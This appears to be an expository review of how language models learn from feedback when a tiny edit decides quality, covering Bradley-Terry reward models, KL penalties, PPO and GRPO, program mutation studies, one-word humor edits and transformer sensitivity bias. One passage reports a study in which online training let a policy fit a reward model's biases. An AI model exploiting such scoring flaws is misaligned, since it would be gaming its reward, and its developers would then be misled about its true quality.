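# Learning from feedback when small edits change output quality sharply

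## How models learn from judgments of their outputs

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers make the model useful, and much of this work follows one pattern: the model writes answers, a person or a program judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose fame Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to the release of ChatGPT. Developers apply the same pattern to prose, computer programs and mathematics, and in all three a very small edit can determine whether the result is good.

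In *SemEval-2020 Task 7*, Hossain, Krumm and colleagues (2020) ran a contest in rating the humor of news headlines in which an editor had replaced a single word. Five judges scored each edited headline from 0 (not funny) to 3 (funny). One original read "Secret Service likely wouldn't have intervened in Trump Jr.-Russia meeting". Replacing "Service" with "Santa" produced an average score of 2.6, while replacing it with "police" produced 0.0. Hossain, Krumm and Gamon (2019), who built the collection, describe such replacements in *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* as approaching "the smallest change that can induce humor in text". Their judges agreed only modestly (0.20 on a scale where 0 means no consensus and 1 full agreement), so an average rating of this kind combines quite different tastes.

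Judging programs depends less on taste. A short Python program adds up a list of prices by looping over `range(len(prices))`, which covers every position in the list. Changing that to `range(len(prices) - 1)` makes the loop stop one item early, which programmers call an off-by-one error. For prices of 3, 5 and 9, the program then returns 8 instead of 17.

The last example is a proof that if 0 < x < 1, then x³ < x. Multiplying x < 1 by the positive number x gives x² < x, and multiplying by x again gives x³ < x². Together, these give x³ < x. If one sign is reversed so that the second step reads x³ > x², that step is false (at x = 1/2, it would mean 1/8 > 1/4), and the conclusion no longer follows. The error is easy to overlook because the conclusion is still true.

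These are near-miss pairs, meaning two outputs that differ by a small edit but clearly differ in true quality. An output is the text, program or proof that a model produces for a prompt. Its true quality is how good it is by the standard that matters, which is correctness for the program and the proof, and audience response for the headline. Training uses scores and comparisons as stand-ins for true quality, which it never uses directly. What happens to learning when one word, operator or sign decides quality, and the scores and comparisons may or may not reflect the difference?

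### The feedback loop

The model in training is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a policy defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In each round of training, the policy samples one or more outputs for a prompt, and a person or a program judges them. For each output, the training algorithm computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that output more probable, then multiplies the change by a number representing how good the output was. A positive number raises the output's probability and a negative number lowers it. The next round uses the updated policy.

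In RLHF, the judgment usually applies to the whole output, as Lambert explains, and many algorithms pass the same number to every token, without identifying the decisive one. Comparing samples can partly make up for this. Suppose the policy samples both versions of the proof above, and the sound one receives +1 and the broken one −1. The two texts are identical before the reversed sign, so the updates from those tokens cancel exactly. The remaining update comes from the sign and the tokens after it. This works only if the policy produces both versions and the judge can tell them apart.

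People cannot judge every sample in a long training run. The standard solution took shape in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. The labelers then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each output a score meant to predict its true quality. In the last stage, the policy (the language model being trained) answered 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all the answers. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time.

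### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, so a reward model has to extract scores from comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

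This is the logistic function of the score difference. If a reward model gives the Santa headline 2.0 and the police headline 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted chance that a judge prefers Santa is 1/1.22, or about 82 percent. Equal scores would give 50 percent. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would yield the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5 because only the difference counts. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they set the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations to 0.

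Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text, often the representation at the last token, into one number. Then they fit the model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. For each pair, the loss is

−log P(chosen output beats rejected output),

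with P from the formula above. In the headline example the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose Santa and 1.70 if the labeler chose police. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the average loss down, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round pushes harder than a pair it already ranks correctly.

The formula also determines the gap between scores that best fits the data. If nine judges in ten prefer A, that gap is log 9, about 2.2. If every judge prefers A, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. To fit a near-miss pair with a clear winner, the network must therefore give very different scores to two texts that are almost the same. It must also preserve what it detects about the edit when it reduces each text to a single number.

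The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Reward models trained on this data predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, so there was little room for improvement. However, these figures are averages over all the sampled pairs. Two answers sampled separately for the same prompt tend to differ in many ways at once, so accuracy on such pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on pairs that differ by one word.

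### Raising the score without straying too far

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to earn the highest average score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. They maximize the average, over prompts x and sampled outputs y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the whole deduction goes by the name of KL penalty. An output that the policy produces ten times as often as the starting model did has a log ratio of 2.3. With β at 0.5, that costs 1.15 points of reward.

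One reason for the penalty, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is that it keeps the policy's outputs close to the samples used to train the reward model. The reward model's scores are most reliable there. Lambert observes that developers who train on problems with checkable answers often turn the penalty off. This is consistent with that reason, because a program that checks answers isn't trained on samples, so the outputs don't need to stay close to any for its scores to be reliable.

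The objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, the odds of output A against output B in a near-miss pair equal their odds under the starting model multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If β is 0.5 and the better output scores 1.5 higher, its odds against the worse one increase by a factor of about 20. If the two outputs score the same, their odds don't change, so a model that starts out writing the faulty price loop as often as the correct one would still do so after perfect optimization. Even a small gap can have a large effect when β is small. With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 7, whether the gap reflects quality or a scoring error. A real training run may not reach this optimum, but the objective pushes the model toward it.

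Most of the work discussed here optimizes models with one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT used, samples a batch of outputs and takes a few update steps on it. For each token it estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the choice turned out than expected, and it stops rewarding further change once the token's probability has moved a set fraction in the favored direction. A value model, which is a second network typically about as large as the policy, supplies the expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8 to 51.7 percent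 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes the price program four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct program receives an advantage of +1.73 and each faulty one −0.58. If all four rewards are equal, as happens when a reward model gives the same score to good and bad versions, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. But if a reward model returns 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.01, dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, even if they are noise. Lambert reports a proposal to leave out the division because of a related problem, that it gives extra weight to questions the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

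Lambert also describes a side effect of the limit that PPO and GRPO both place on changes to a token's probability. Once the probability has moved past the limit, the token drops out of the update. This can keep the model from learning to reliably produce a rare but important token, such as a key step in an argument. An edit that turns a bad output into a good one may well consist of such a token.

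### Where the judgments come from, and when

PPO and GRPO can use a numerical reward from any source. A learned reward model can score anything from a headline to a proof, but a small edit changes its score only to the extent that its training comparisons showed that such edits matter. An exact checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker, runs or verifies the output to decide whether it has a defined property. A small edit flips the result only if it changes whether the output has that property. Fixed preference pairs are outputs that someone compared in advance. They carry information about a small edit only if some pairs contain versions with and without such an edit.

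An exact checker may measure only part of an output's quality. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a program that compares the model's final answer to a reference answer. They removed every problem that asks for a proof, because matching answers does not verify a proof; the broken proof about x³, for example, has a correct last line.

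Preference learning methods also differ in when the outputs are generated. In offline preference learning, the policy trains on a fixed set of compared outputs and adds no new samples. In online preference learning, it trains on outputs sampled from its current version and scored during training. InstructGPT's last stage was online in this sense, although its reward model had learned from comparisons that labelers made beforehand.

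Lanchantin and colleagues treat the difference between online and offline training as a matter of degree, measured by the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. A refresh after every update is fully online, and no refresh at all is offline. They varied this number while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Before this training, the model scored 47.4 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Offline training raised the score to 53.7 percent, and fully online training raised it to 58.7 percent. Refreshing only once every hundred updates did just as well, at 58.9 percent, so the samples apparently need to be recent but don't need to come from the current model.

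Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer an explanation for such results. They prove that, in a simplified mathematical setting with large enough batches, each online update makes the next batch of samples more informative, while a learner limited to samples from the initial policy improves at a slower rate. But fresh sampling can only use what the policy produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the policy never writes the correct loop, no judge can prefer it, whereas a fixed set could include it.

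Online training does not always outperform offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO rose to roughly 0.6 above its baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline, even though the same reward model scored the outputs for both. *CroCo* attributes the gap to online training repeatedly scoring the policy's changing outputs, which let the policy fit the reward model's biases, whereas the offline run used the scores only once, to label a dataset.

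## What a sharp change in quality is, and how common it is in code, proofs, jokes and poems

Whether a change in quality counts as sharp depends on the size of the edit behind it, so a definition has to start with a way of measuring edits. For text the usual measure is edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, counted in characters, words or tokens. If q stands for true quality and d for distance, the Lipschitz ratio of two outputs A and B is

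|q(A) − q(B)| / d(A, B).

The Santa and police headlines differ by one word and 2.6 points, a ratio of 2.6 points per word. The faulty price loop adds two tokens, a minus sign and a 1. If a correct program has quality 1 and an incorrect one 0, the ratio is 0.5 per token. The same edit adds four characters, including spaces, which makes the ratio 0.25 per character, so ratios are comparable only when their units match.

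The largest ratio over all pairs describes the worst case, which is uninformative when quality is pass-or-fail. Along any chain of single-token edits from a correct program to an incorrect one, quality must drop from 1 to 0 at some step, so a ratio of 1 always occurs. The cliff rate is more useful. It is the share of single edits to an output that change its quality by at least a chosen amount, and it depends on the starting output, the kinds of edit allowed and the size of change required. A cliff is a place where a small edit causes such a large change. Chemists similarly speak of activity cliffs when two very similar molecules differ greatly in potency. An edit that leaves true quality unchanged is a neutral edit.

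### Distance in text and distance in behavior

Changing one character in a program can change its behavior on almost every input, while programs with hardly a line in common can behave alike. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2018) gives two functions with very different code that both return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the numbers with each other, and the other sorts them and returns the first.

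One could therefore measure the distance between two programs by the share of inputs on which their results differ. Suppose quality is the share of inputs a program gets right. Inputs on which the programs agree contribute equally to both scores, so the scores can't differ by more than the share on which the programs disagree. The Lipschitz ratio is then never above 1, and quality has no cliffs under this distance. However, measuring the distance requires running both programs, and the closest equivalent for jokes is trying them on an audience. A model that reads only the text has to work out the behavior from it.

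### Ten edits to one function

This Python function returns the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Its quality here is the share of correct results on ten inputs: the six orderings of 3, 5 and 9, the two orderings of 3 and 5, and the one-element lists [3] and [5]. The original gets all ten right. Each edit below inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

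| Edit | What happens | Correct of 10 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | A tie replaces `best` with an equal number | 10 | Neutral |
| `if` becomes `while` | The inner line still runs at most once per number | 10 | Neutral |
| `best = x` becomes `best = +x` | The plus sign has no effect | 10 | Neutral |
| `a[0]` becomes `a[1]` | One-element lists cause a crash | 8 | Partly harmful |
| `return best` becomes `return x` | The function returns the last number | 5 | Partly harmful |
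| `best = x` becomes `best = a` | The result is right only if the first number is the largest | 5 | Partly harmful |
| `>` becomes `<` | The function returns the smallest number | 2 | Partly harmful |
| `in a` becomes `in best` | The program crashes trying to loop over a number | 0 | Fatal |
| `return` disappears | The function returns nothing | 0 | Fatal |
| The colon after `for x in a` disappears | Python rejects the program | 0 | Fatal |

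Six of the ten edits (60 percent) are cliffs if a cliff means losing at least half the correct results. The rate is 70 percent if any loss counts and 30 percent if only total failure counts. The rate also depends on the inputs. Most programmers would call the edit that returns the smallest number fatal, but it doesn't count as a total failure here, only because the smallest number in a one-element list is also the largest.

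### Why spoiling is easier than repairing

Replacing `<` with `>` or `>=` repairs the program in one edit. The function has 27 tokens, so if each could be replaced with any of 20 others, there would be 540 possible substitutions. Nearly all of them would leave the program wrong or make it worse.

A counting argument shows that whenever bad sequences outnumber good ones, a random edit is more likely, on average, to spoil a good sequence than to repair a bad one. Of all token sequences of a given length, G are good and B are bad. Each has N possible single-token substitutions, and every substitution has a reverse, so the number that turn a good sequence bad, E, equals the number that turn a bad one good. On average, E/(G × N) of the substitutions in a good sequence spoil it and E/(B × N) of those in a bad one repair it, so the spoiling rate is B/G times the repair rate. If bad programs outnumber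 good ones a million to one and 70 percent of edits to a good program spoil it, then on average 0.7 in a million edits to a bad program repair it.

A small random edit is much more likely to fix a near miss than the average bad program, since by definition at least one such edit repairs a near miss. Even so, a policy that makes small random changes to a bad output will seldom produce a good one, though it will produce plenty of bad examples to learn from if it starts from a good output.

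### Random edits to real programs

The ten edits above were chosen to show a range of outcomes, so their cliff rate can't be used to estimate the rate for random edits. Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas tested random edits in *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing*. They collected solutions to 14 small programming tasks in ten languages and made one random change to a token or character at a time. Of 261,667 edited programs, 7 percent still produced the original output, 16 percent ran to the end but produced a wrong output, and 77 percent failed to compile, crashed or ran too long. By a strict pass-or-fail standard, the cliff rate was 93 percent.

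The rate varied with the kind of edit. Raising or lowering a whole number by 1, which imitates an off-by-one error, left the output unchanged in about 16 percent of cases and produced a wrong output in 60 percent. Replacing a random token with another left the output unchanged in 3 percent of cases and produced a wrong output in 5 percent, because most of the edited programs didn't compile.

A compiler catches most of these failures immediately. Failures that run to the end but produce wrong output are harder for a judge that only reads the code, and they made up 70 percent of the edited programs that ran to the end. They were also more common in some languages than others. Wrong output came from 36 percent of edited PHP programs, compared with 8 percent in C++, whose stricter data type rules block more mistakes before the program runs.

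Schulte and colleagues used coarser edits and found far more neutral ones, meaning edits after which the program still compiled and passed every test. They copied, deleted or swapped whole statements in C programs, or single instructions in the assembly code that a compiler produces from them. Moving whole statements usually keeps the code grammatical, unlike moving random tokens. The team made at least 200 variants of each program with each operation, editing only code that the tests execute. They counted variants that compiled to identical code only once.

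Across 22 programs, Schulte and colleagues found that 36.8 percent of the mutations were neutral in this sense, and no program fell below 21.2 percent. They present this as a challenge to the common belief that software is brittle. The result refutes the idea that nearly every change breaks a program, but most mutations, about 63 percent, still turned a passing program into a failing one.

Many neutral edits are neutral because they change details of a computation that never reach the output. The team inspected 35 neutral variants of a bubble sort program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly and met the specification. At least 29 were not strictly equivalent to the original. Twelve printed different white space, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did redundant work. Schulte and colleagues also cite an implementation of AES encryption that another team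 formally verified, changed in a detail the specification left open, and verified again.

### What passing the tests leaves open

A variant that passes a test suite may still be worse than the original. If the tests for `largest` contained only the six orderings of 3, 5 and 9, the `a[1]` edit would pass them all but crash on a list with one number. Weak tests therefore lower the measured cliff rate.

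Schulte and colleagues considered this objection. In their four sorting programs, whose tests execute every statement and every assembly instruction, an average of 26.7 percent of mutations were neutral. The average was 29.8 percent for four programs from a collection built for research on testing, and 43.7 percent for larger programs from everyday use, which had less thorough tests. The team stresses how little these averages vary. But the 17-point gap between the sorting programs and the everyday programs suggests that weak tests account for some of the highest figures, although the groups also differ in size and purpose. When the test for bubble sort required only that the program compile and run without crashing, 84.8 percent of mutations passed.

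A replication in Java supports the main finding, though with a lower rate of neutral variants. Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, added, deleted and replaced statements in six widely used libraries. Of 180,207 variants, 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed the tests. The team reports a neutral rate of 23.9 percent, counting only variants that compiled. Schulte and colleagues include variants that don't compile in the total, which would make the Java rate 13 percent.

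Harrand and colleagues also found that neutral edits don't cluster where tests are few. The number of tests that execute a statement explained about 0.2 percent of the variation in neutral rates. But the number of tests is a crude measure of what they check, and some of the neutral variants the team read by hand were plain bugs that weak tests had missed. Other cases are debatable. In the Gson library, one edit disabled a method that converts type descriptions into a form a program can save, yet all 624 tests that run the method still passed. Harrand and colleagues classify the lost feature as optional, but a user who relies on it would call the edit a bug.

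### Neutral edits and the search for programs

Program synthesis automatically constructs programs that meet a specification. One family of methods keeps a population of candidate programs, edits them, scores the results and continues from the best. Researchers picture this search as movement over a fitness landscape, which consists of the candidates, a rule that determines which candidates are neighbors, and a score for each candidate.

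Neutral edits, which leave the score unchanged, form flat regions in this landscape. In these regions the score gives no direction for improvement, just as a group of equally scored samples gives GRPO no advantage to learn from. According to *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009), populations in such regions typically go long periods without progress, broken by short bursts of rapid improvement.

Neutral edits still help a search, because they let it change a program without losing what it has already achieved, and each one brings different programs within reach. In the function above, `>` and `>=` give the same largest number. If the task later changed so that the function also had to report where that number last occurs, the version with `>=` would be a step closer to a solution. Schulte and colleagues accumulated neutral edits in a short sorting program, discarding every variant that failed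 a test. After 250 edits they still had a population of working programs, and these were more tolerant of further mutations than the original.

They also tested whether neutral variants could fix bugs that nobody had yet found. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back a test for each bug while generating 5,000 neutral variants of each program. An average of 18.8 variants per program, or 0.4 percent, fixed a planted bug. Together the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, and in three programs they fixed none. Repairs were possible but rare, as the counting argument predicts. Of the repairs, 88 percent changed code more than five lines away from the bug and compensated for it there.

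Some repairs need a combination of edits. *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) found that 4.63 percent of the repairs in its study came from mutations whose benefits depended on each other. A search that judges each edit separately can miss such repairs. Neutral edits help because they let a program keep part of a combination until the search finds the rest.

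In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg, a system that repaired C programs by copying, deleting and rearranging their existing code. They report that about 30 percent of source-code mutations were harmless across several studies, and suggest that this tolerance lets a search range more widely without fatal consequences. They consider it an open question why software has this tolerance.

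Language models have changed what counts as a neighbor, because they rewrite a program partly according to its meaning. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats two programs as neighbors if a model wrote one from the other, since there is no well-defined distance between algorithms. Its maps of searches on six tasks with six models show rugged landscapes with many separate peaks of similar height.

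The share of candidates that came close to the best score depended heavily on the task. In most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80 percent of the programs fell in the best fifth of the range of scores. In symbolic regression, where the goal is a formula that fits data, 98 percent were far from the best. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive formulas are, since a minor change to a function or parameter often alters the fit substantially. These figures show how much the landscape of scores differs between tasks even when a language model makes the edits, but they don't measure how often a small edit changes quality sharply, because the search chose which programs to build on.

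*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines a separate question, whether such edits explore widely. In the study, models rewrite programs repeatedly, with no selection for quality, to see whether the programs become more diverse or drift toward a few familiar forms.

### One word in a headline

The Santa and police headlines come from Humicroedit, a collection in which editors made serious headlines funny. The Unfun corpus, another collection of edited headlines, comes from an online game whose players made satirical headlines serious.

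For Humicroedit, Hossain and colleagues had three editors try to make each of about 5,000 Reddit headlines funny by replacing one noun, verb or named entity. Every editor had passed a test of comic ability. Half of the 15,095 edited headlines had an average funniness rating of 0.8 or less, where 1 means slightly funny, and only about a tenth reached 1.8. Adding humor with one word is evidently hard, even for people selected for the task who are free to choose the word.

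The choice of replacement word can decide whether an edited headline is funny. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 7*, reproduce a headline from the collection, "Chibok girls reunited with families", in which replacing "families" with "smartphones" scored 1.8 and replacing it with "cats" scored 0.0. With five judges, one judge changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.2. A cliff rate for humor therefore needs a threshold well above 0.2, or it will count disagreement among judges as a change in quality.

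The Unfun corpus comes from West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*. Players edited headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* to make them pass as real news, changing as few words as possible. Other players then rated how serious the results seemed. One player changed "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" to "Bob Dylan diagnosed with bipolar disorder". The first release contained 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the edited versions differed from the original by a single word.

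These edits often failed. Among edited headlines with at least two ratings, players agreed that 36 percent were serious and that 32 percent were still satirical, and they were divided on the rest. But the standard was demanding, since players agreed that a genuine news headline was serious only 57 percent of the time. *The Onion* accepts 16 of the roughly 600 headlines its writers propose each week, or about 3 percent. Comparing this with the 36 percent suggests the asymmetry but doesn't measure it precisely, because winning an editor's approval is a different standard from passing as news.

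In both collections, the decisive words tend to come late in the headline. Hossain and colleagues found that the average rating rose steeply when the replaced word was near the end. In 254 successful edits that changed exactly one phrase, West and Horvitz found that the changed phrase was disproportionately often the last one, where a joke's punchline would be. Noun phrases made up 89 percent of the changed phrases but only 59 percent of all phrases in the original headlines.

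West and Horvitz also explain why so few substitutes work. In most of these headlines, the comic phrase and its serious replacement share one property that matters and clash on another. God and Bob Dylan are both unpredictable, but unpredictability can be a symptom only in a human. A writer has to find a word that meets both conditions, which is harder than the player's task of removing the joke with any word that fits the sentence.

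*Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same imbalance in language models, which it tested on making satirical headlines serious and serious headlines satirical. Annotators took 49 percent of GPT-4's serious versions for real news, against 33 percent of those by human players, although GPT-4 changed more words (3.8 on average, against 2.9). They rated 10 percent of GPT-4's satirical headlines funny, against 24 percent of *The Onion*'s. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results don't show how well current models write satire.

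A much simpler method from the same study used RoBERTa, an older language model, to find words that were improbable in context and replace them with the most probable alternative. Annotators took 30 percent of the results for real news, nearly the rate for human players. Removing a joke is easier than creating one because substituting the expected word tends to remove the joke, while substituting an unexpected word doesn't reliably produce one.

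Horvitz and colleagues also found that near-miss pairs are valuable training data. They trained a classifier to separate satirical headlines from serious ones and tested it on pairs from the Unfun corpus. Its accuracy was 66 percent when the serious training examples were unrelated news headlines, 76.5 percent when they were GPT-4's serious rewrites of satirical headlines, and 80 percent when they were the players' rewrites.

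### Slips and fatal steps in proofs

The work needed to fix an error in a proof depends little on how many symbols the error changes. Consider a proof that x³ < x when 0 < x < 1, which uses the steps x² < x and x³ < x². Weakening the second step to x³ ≤ x² is a neutral edit, because the two steps still imply x³ < x. Reversing the inequality to x³ > x² is a repairable slip, because a reader can see the intended step and restore it without changing the plan of the argument.

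Changing the assumption to 0 < x ≤ 1, again by one symbol, makes the claim false, because the two sides are equal at x = 1. No repair to the steps can save it. Even when a theorem is true, small edits may not be enough to fix a flawed proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors suffice for any map. In 1890 Percy Heawood found a flaw in it that no small edit could fix. The theorem is correct, but mathematicians had no valid proof until 1976.

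How sharply an edit lowers a proof's grade depends on the grading scale. If proofs are marked only as valid or invalid, a repairable slip gets the same mark as a fatal error, but with partial credit it loses only a few points. Counts of how often random edits are neutral, repairable or fatal exist for programs but are hard to find for proofs.

### Meter, rhyme and word choice in poems

A program can largely check some properties of a poem, such as meter and rhyme, but only readers can judge others. Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" has ten syllables with alternating stress, and "day" rhymes with "May" two lines later. Replacing "day" with "night" keeps the meter but loses the rhyme, while replacing it with "morning" breaks both. A program with a pronouncing dictionary can usually detect these changes, but a modern dictionary would reject the same sonnet's rhyme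 of "temperate" with "date".

Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" keeps both meter and rhyme, so the program would detect no change. But the compliment no longer works for readers, because the next line calls the beloved "more lovely and more temperate" than the day. Readers might well disagree about how much the line loses with "autumn's".

There are few measurements of such edits. Poetry appears to have no dataset like Humicroedit, which contains thousands of one-word changes with several ratings for each, so nobody can yet say how often changing one word in a poem sharply changes its quality.

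## Why learned reward models tend to miss small decisive changes

A near-miss pair with a clear winner calls for a large gap in score, and a simple bound shows why that is hard for a reward model whose score changes gradually. Suppose no single edit can change the score by more than K. A chain of d single edits connects two outputs at edit distance d, so

|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ K × d(A, B).

If a reward model's score can change by at most K = 0.1 per edit, two outputs that differ by one edit differ in score by at most 0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the better output at most a 52.5 percent chance of winning. If 95 percent of judges prefer it, matching their choices requires a score gap of log 19, or about 2.94. The model could produce a gap that large only between outputs at least 30 edits apart.

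Training penalizes this shortfall, but often weakly. With a gap of 0.1, the average loss on such a pair is 0.65, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin flip, while a gap of 2.94 would reduce it to 0.20. But if only one training pair in a thousand is of this kind, fixing all of them lowers the overall loss by just 0.00045, less than a slight improvement on the other 999 pairs would.

The bound is restrictive only if K is small, and a neural network's design does not force K to be small. Multiplying every score by 30 would raise K from 0.1 to 3, which is enough for the near-miss pair. But it would also multiply the gaps between ordinary outputs by 30, making the model almost certain about pairs on which judges disagree. The size of K therefore matters less than how strongly the score responds to a decisive edit compared with everything else in the text.

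### When a small gap is outweighed

If a test uses two outputs that differ only in the decisive edit, and checks only whether a reward model scores the better one higher, a score gap of 0.1 counts the same as a gap of 3.

Outputs that a policy samples separately also differ in length, wording and layout. Suppose these irrelevant differences add a normally distributed amount to the score gap, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the decisive edit raises the score by 0.1, the better output scores higher in only 58 percent of pairs, compared with practically all pairs if the edit raises it by 2.94.

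Irrelevant differences can also systematically favor the worse output. If labelers usually preferred programs with tidy explanations, a reward model might add 0.3 for a tidy explanation and 0.1 for a correct loop. The faulty price loop with a tidy explanation would then score 0.2 higher than the correct loop without one. Even a one-word edit can introduce an irrelevant difference, because the new word may be longer or rarer than the old one.

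### Boolean sensitivity

Theorists often study which functions networks learn easily using strings of bits as inputs, where an edit flips a single bit. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs of a given length.

The parity of a three-bit string is whether its number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so its average sensitivity is 3. The majority is whether the string has more ones than zeros. No single flip changes the majority of 000 or 111, but in each of the other six strings, flipping either of the two matching bits changes it. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

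The cliff rate is the share of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. It is 100 percent for three-bit parity and 50 percent for three-bit majority. As strings get longer, the rate stays at 100 percent for parity but falls toward zero for majority, because most long strings aren't close to a tie.

### Why transformers favor less sensitive functions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are the reward models built from them. A transformer's central operation, attention, takes weighted averages over positions in the input, so a single position usually has little weight when the input is long. Layer normalization divides a set of internal values by their spread, which amplifies small differences when the spread is tiny. Transformers can represent parity this way, but Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*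 that either the model's parameters or the amplification must then grow with the length of the input.

Hahn and Rofin's main result is a lower bound on how steep the minimum is at such a solution. A minimum is steep if the loss is low there but rises sharply when the parameters change slightly. They measure steepness by adding a tiny random change to the parameters and averaging the squared change in the output. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that on long enough inputs this average is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity the bound is close to 1, the error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority it falls to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect difficulty.

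Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits agreed with the theory. Steepness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority and two functions less sensitive than majority.

Another experiment by Hahn and Rofin is closer to the situation of a reward model, which learns from a sample of comparisons and must generalize to the rest. They drew random functions on 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used the trained models to label all of them. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and sensitivity fell further with fewer training examples. When the training data fit more than one function, the transformers tended to learn one that was smoother than the true function.

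In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. They prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with randomly drawn parameters has many such inputs at every sufficiently large length. Functions with no such inputs, including parity, therefore occupy zero volume in parameter space, and random initialization almost surely doesn't produce them. This bias doesn't just reflect which functions are most numerous, since a uniformly random Boolean function has at least one such input only about 63 percent of the time.

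However, the theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, and Kövér and colleagues report that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. They call a function "provably unlearnable" if failures must appear at some length, even if that length is longer than any input used in practice.

### Learning from noisy inputs

Errors in the data can strengthen the preference for smooth functions. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network would still learn the function that produced its labels when its inputs contained errors. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the bits at random before giving the string to the network.

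Suppose three-bit strings are all equally likely, and only 111 has the label 1. Each bit has a 25 percent chance of flipping before the network receives the string. When the network receives 111, the chance that the original string was also 111 is 0.75³, or 42 percent, so the best guess is still 0. A network that predicts the noisy data as well as possible therefore always answers 0 and mislabels 111.

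Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits. Transformers typically failed to learn the true function, even when they reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data. They did much better on parity over a small number of relevant bits and on majority over a small odd number. For these functions, the best predictor on noisy inputs is the true function itself.

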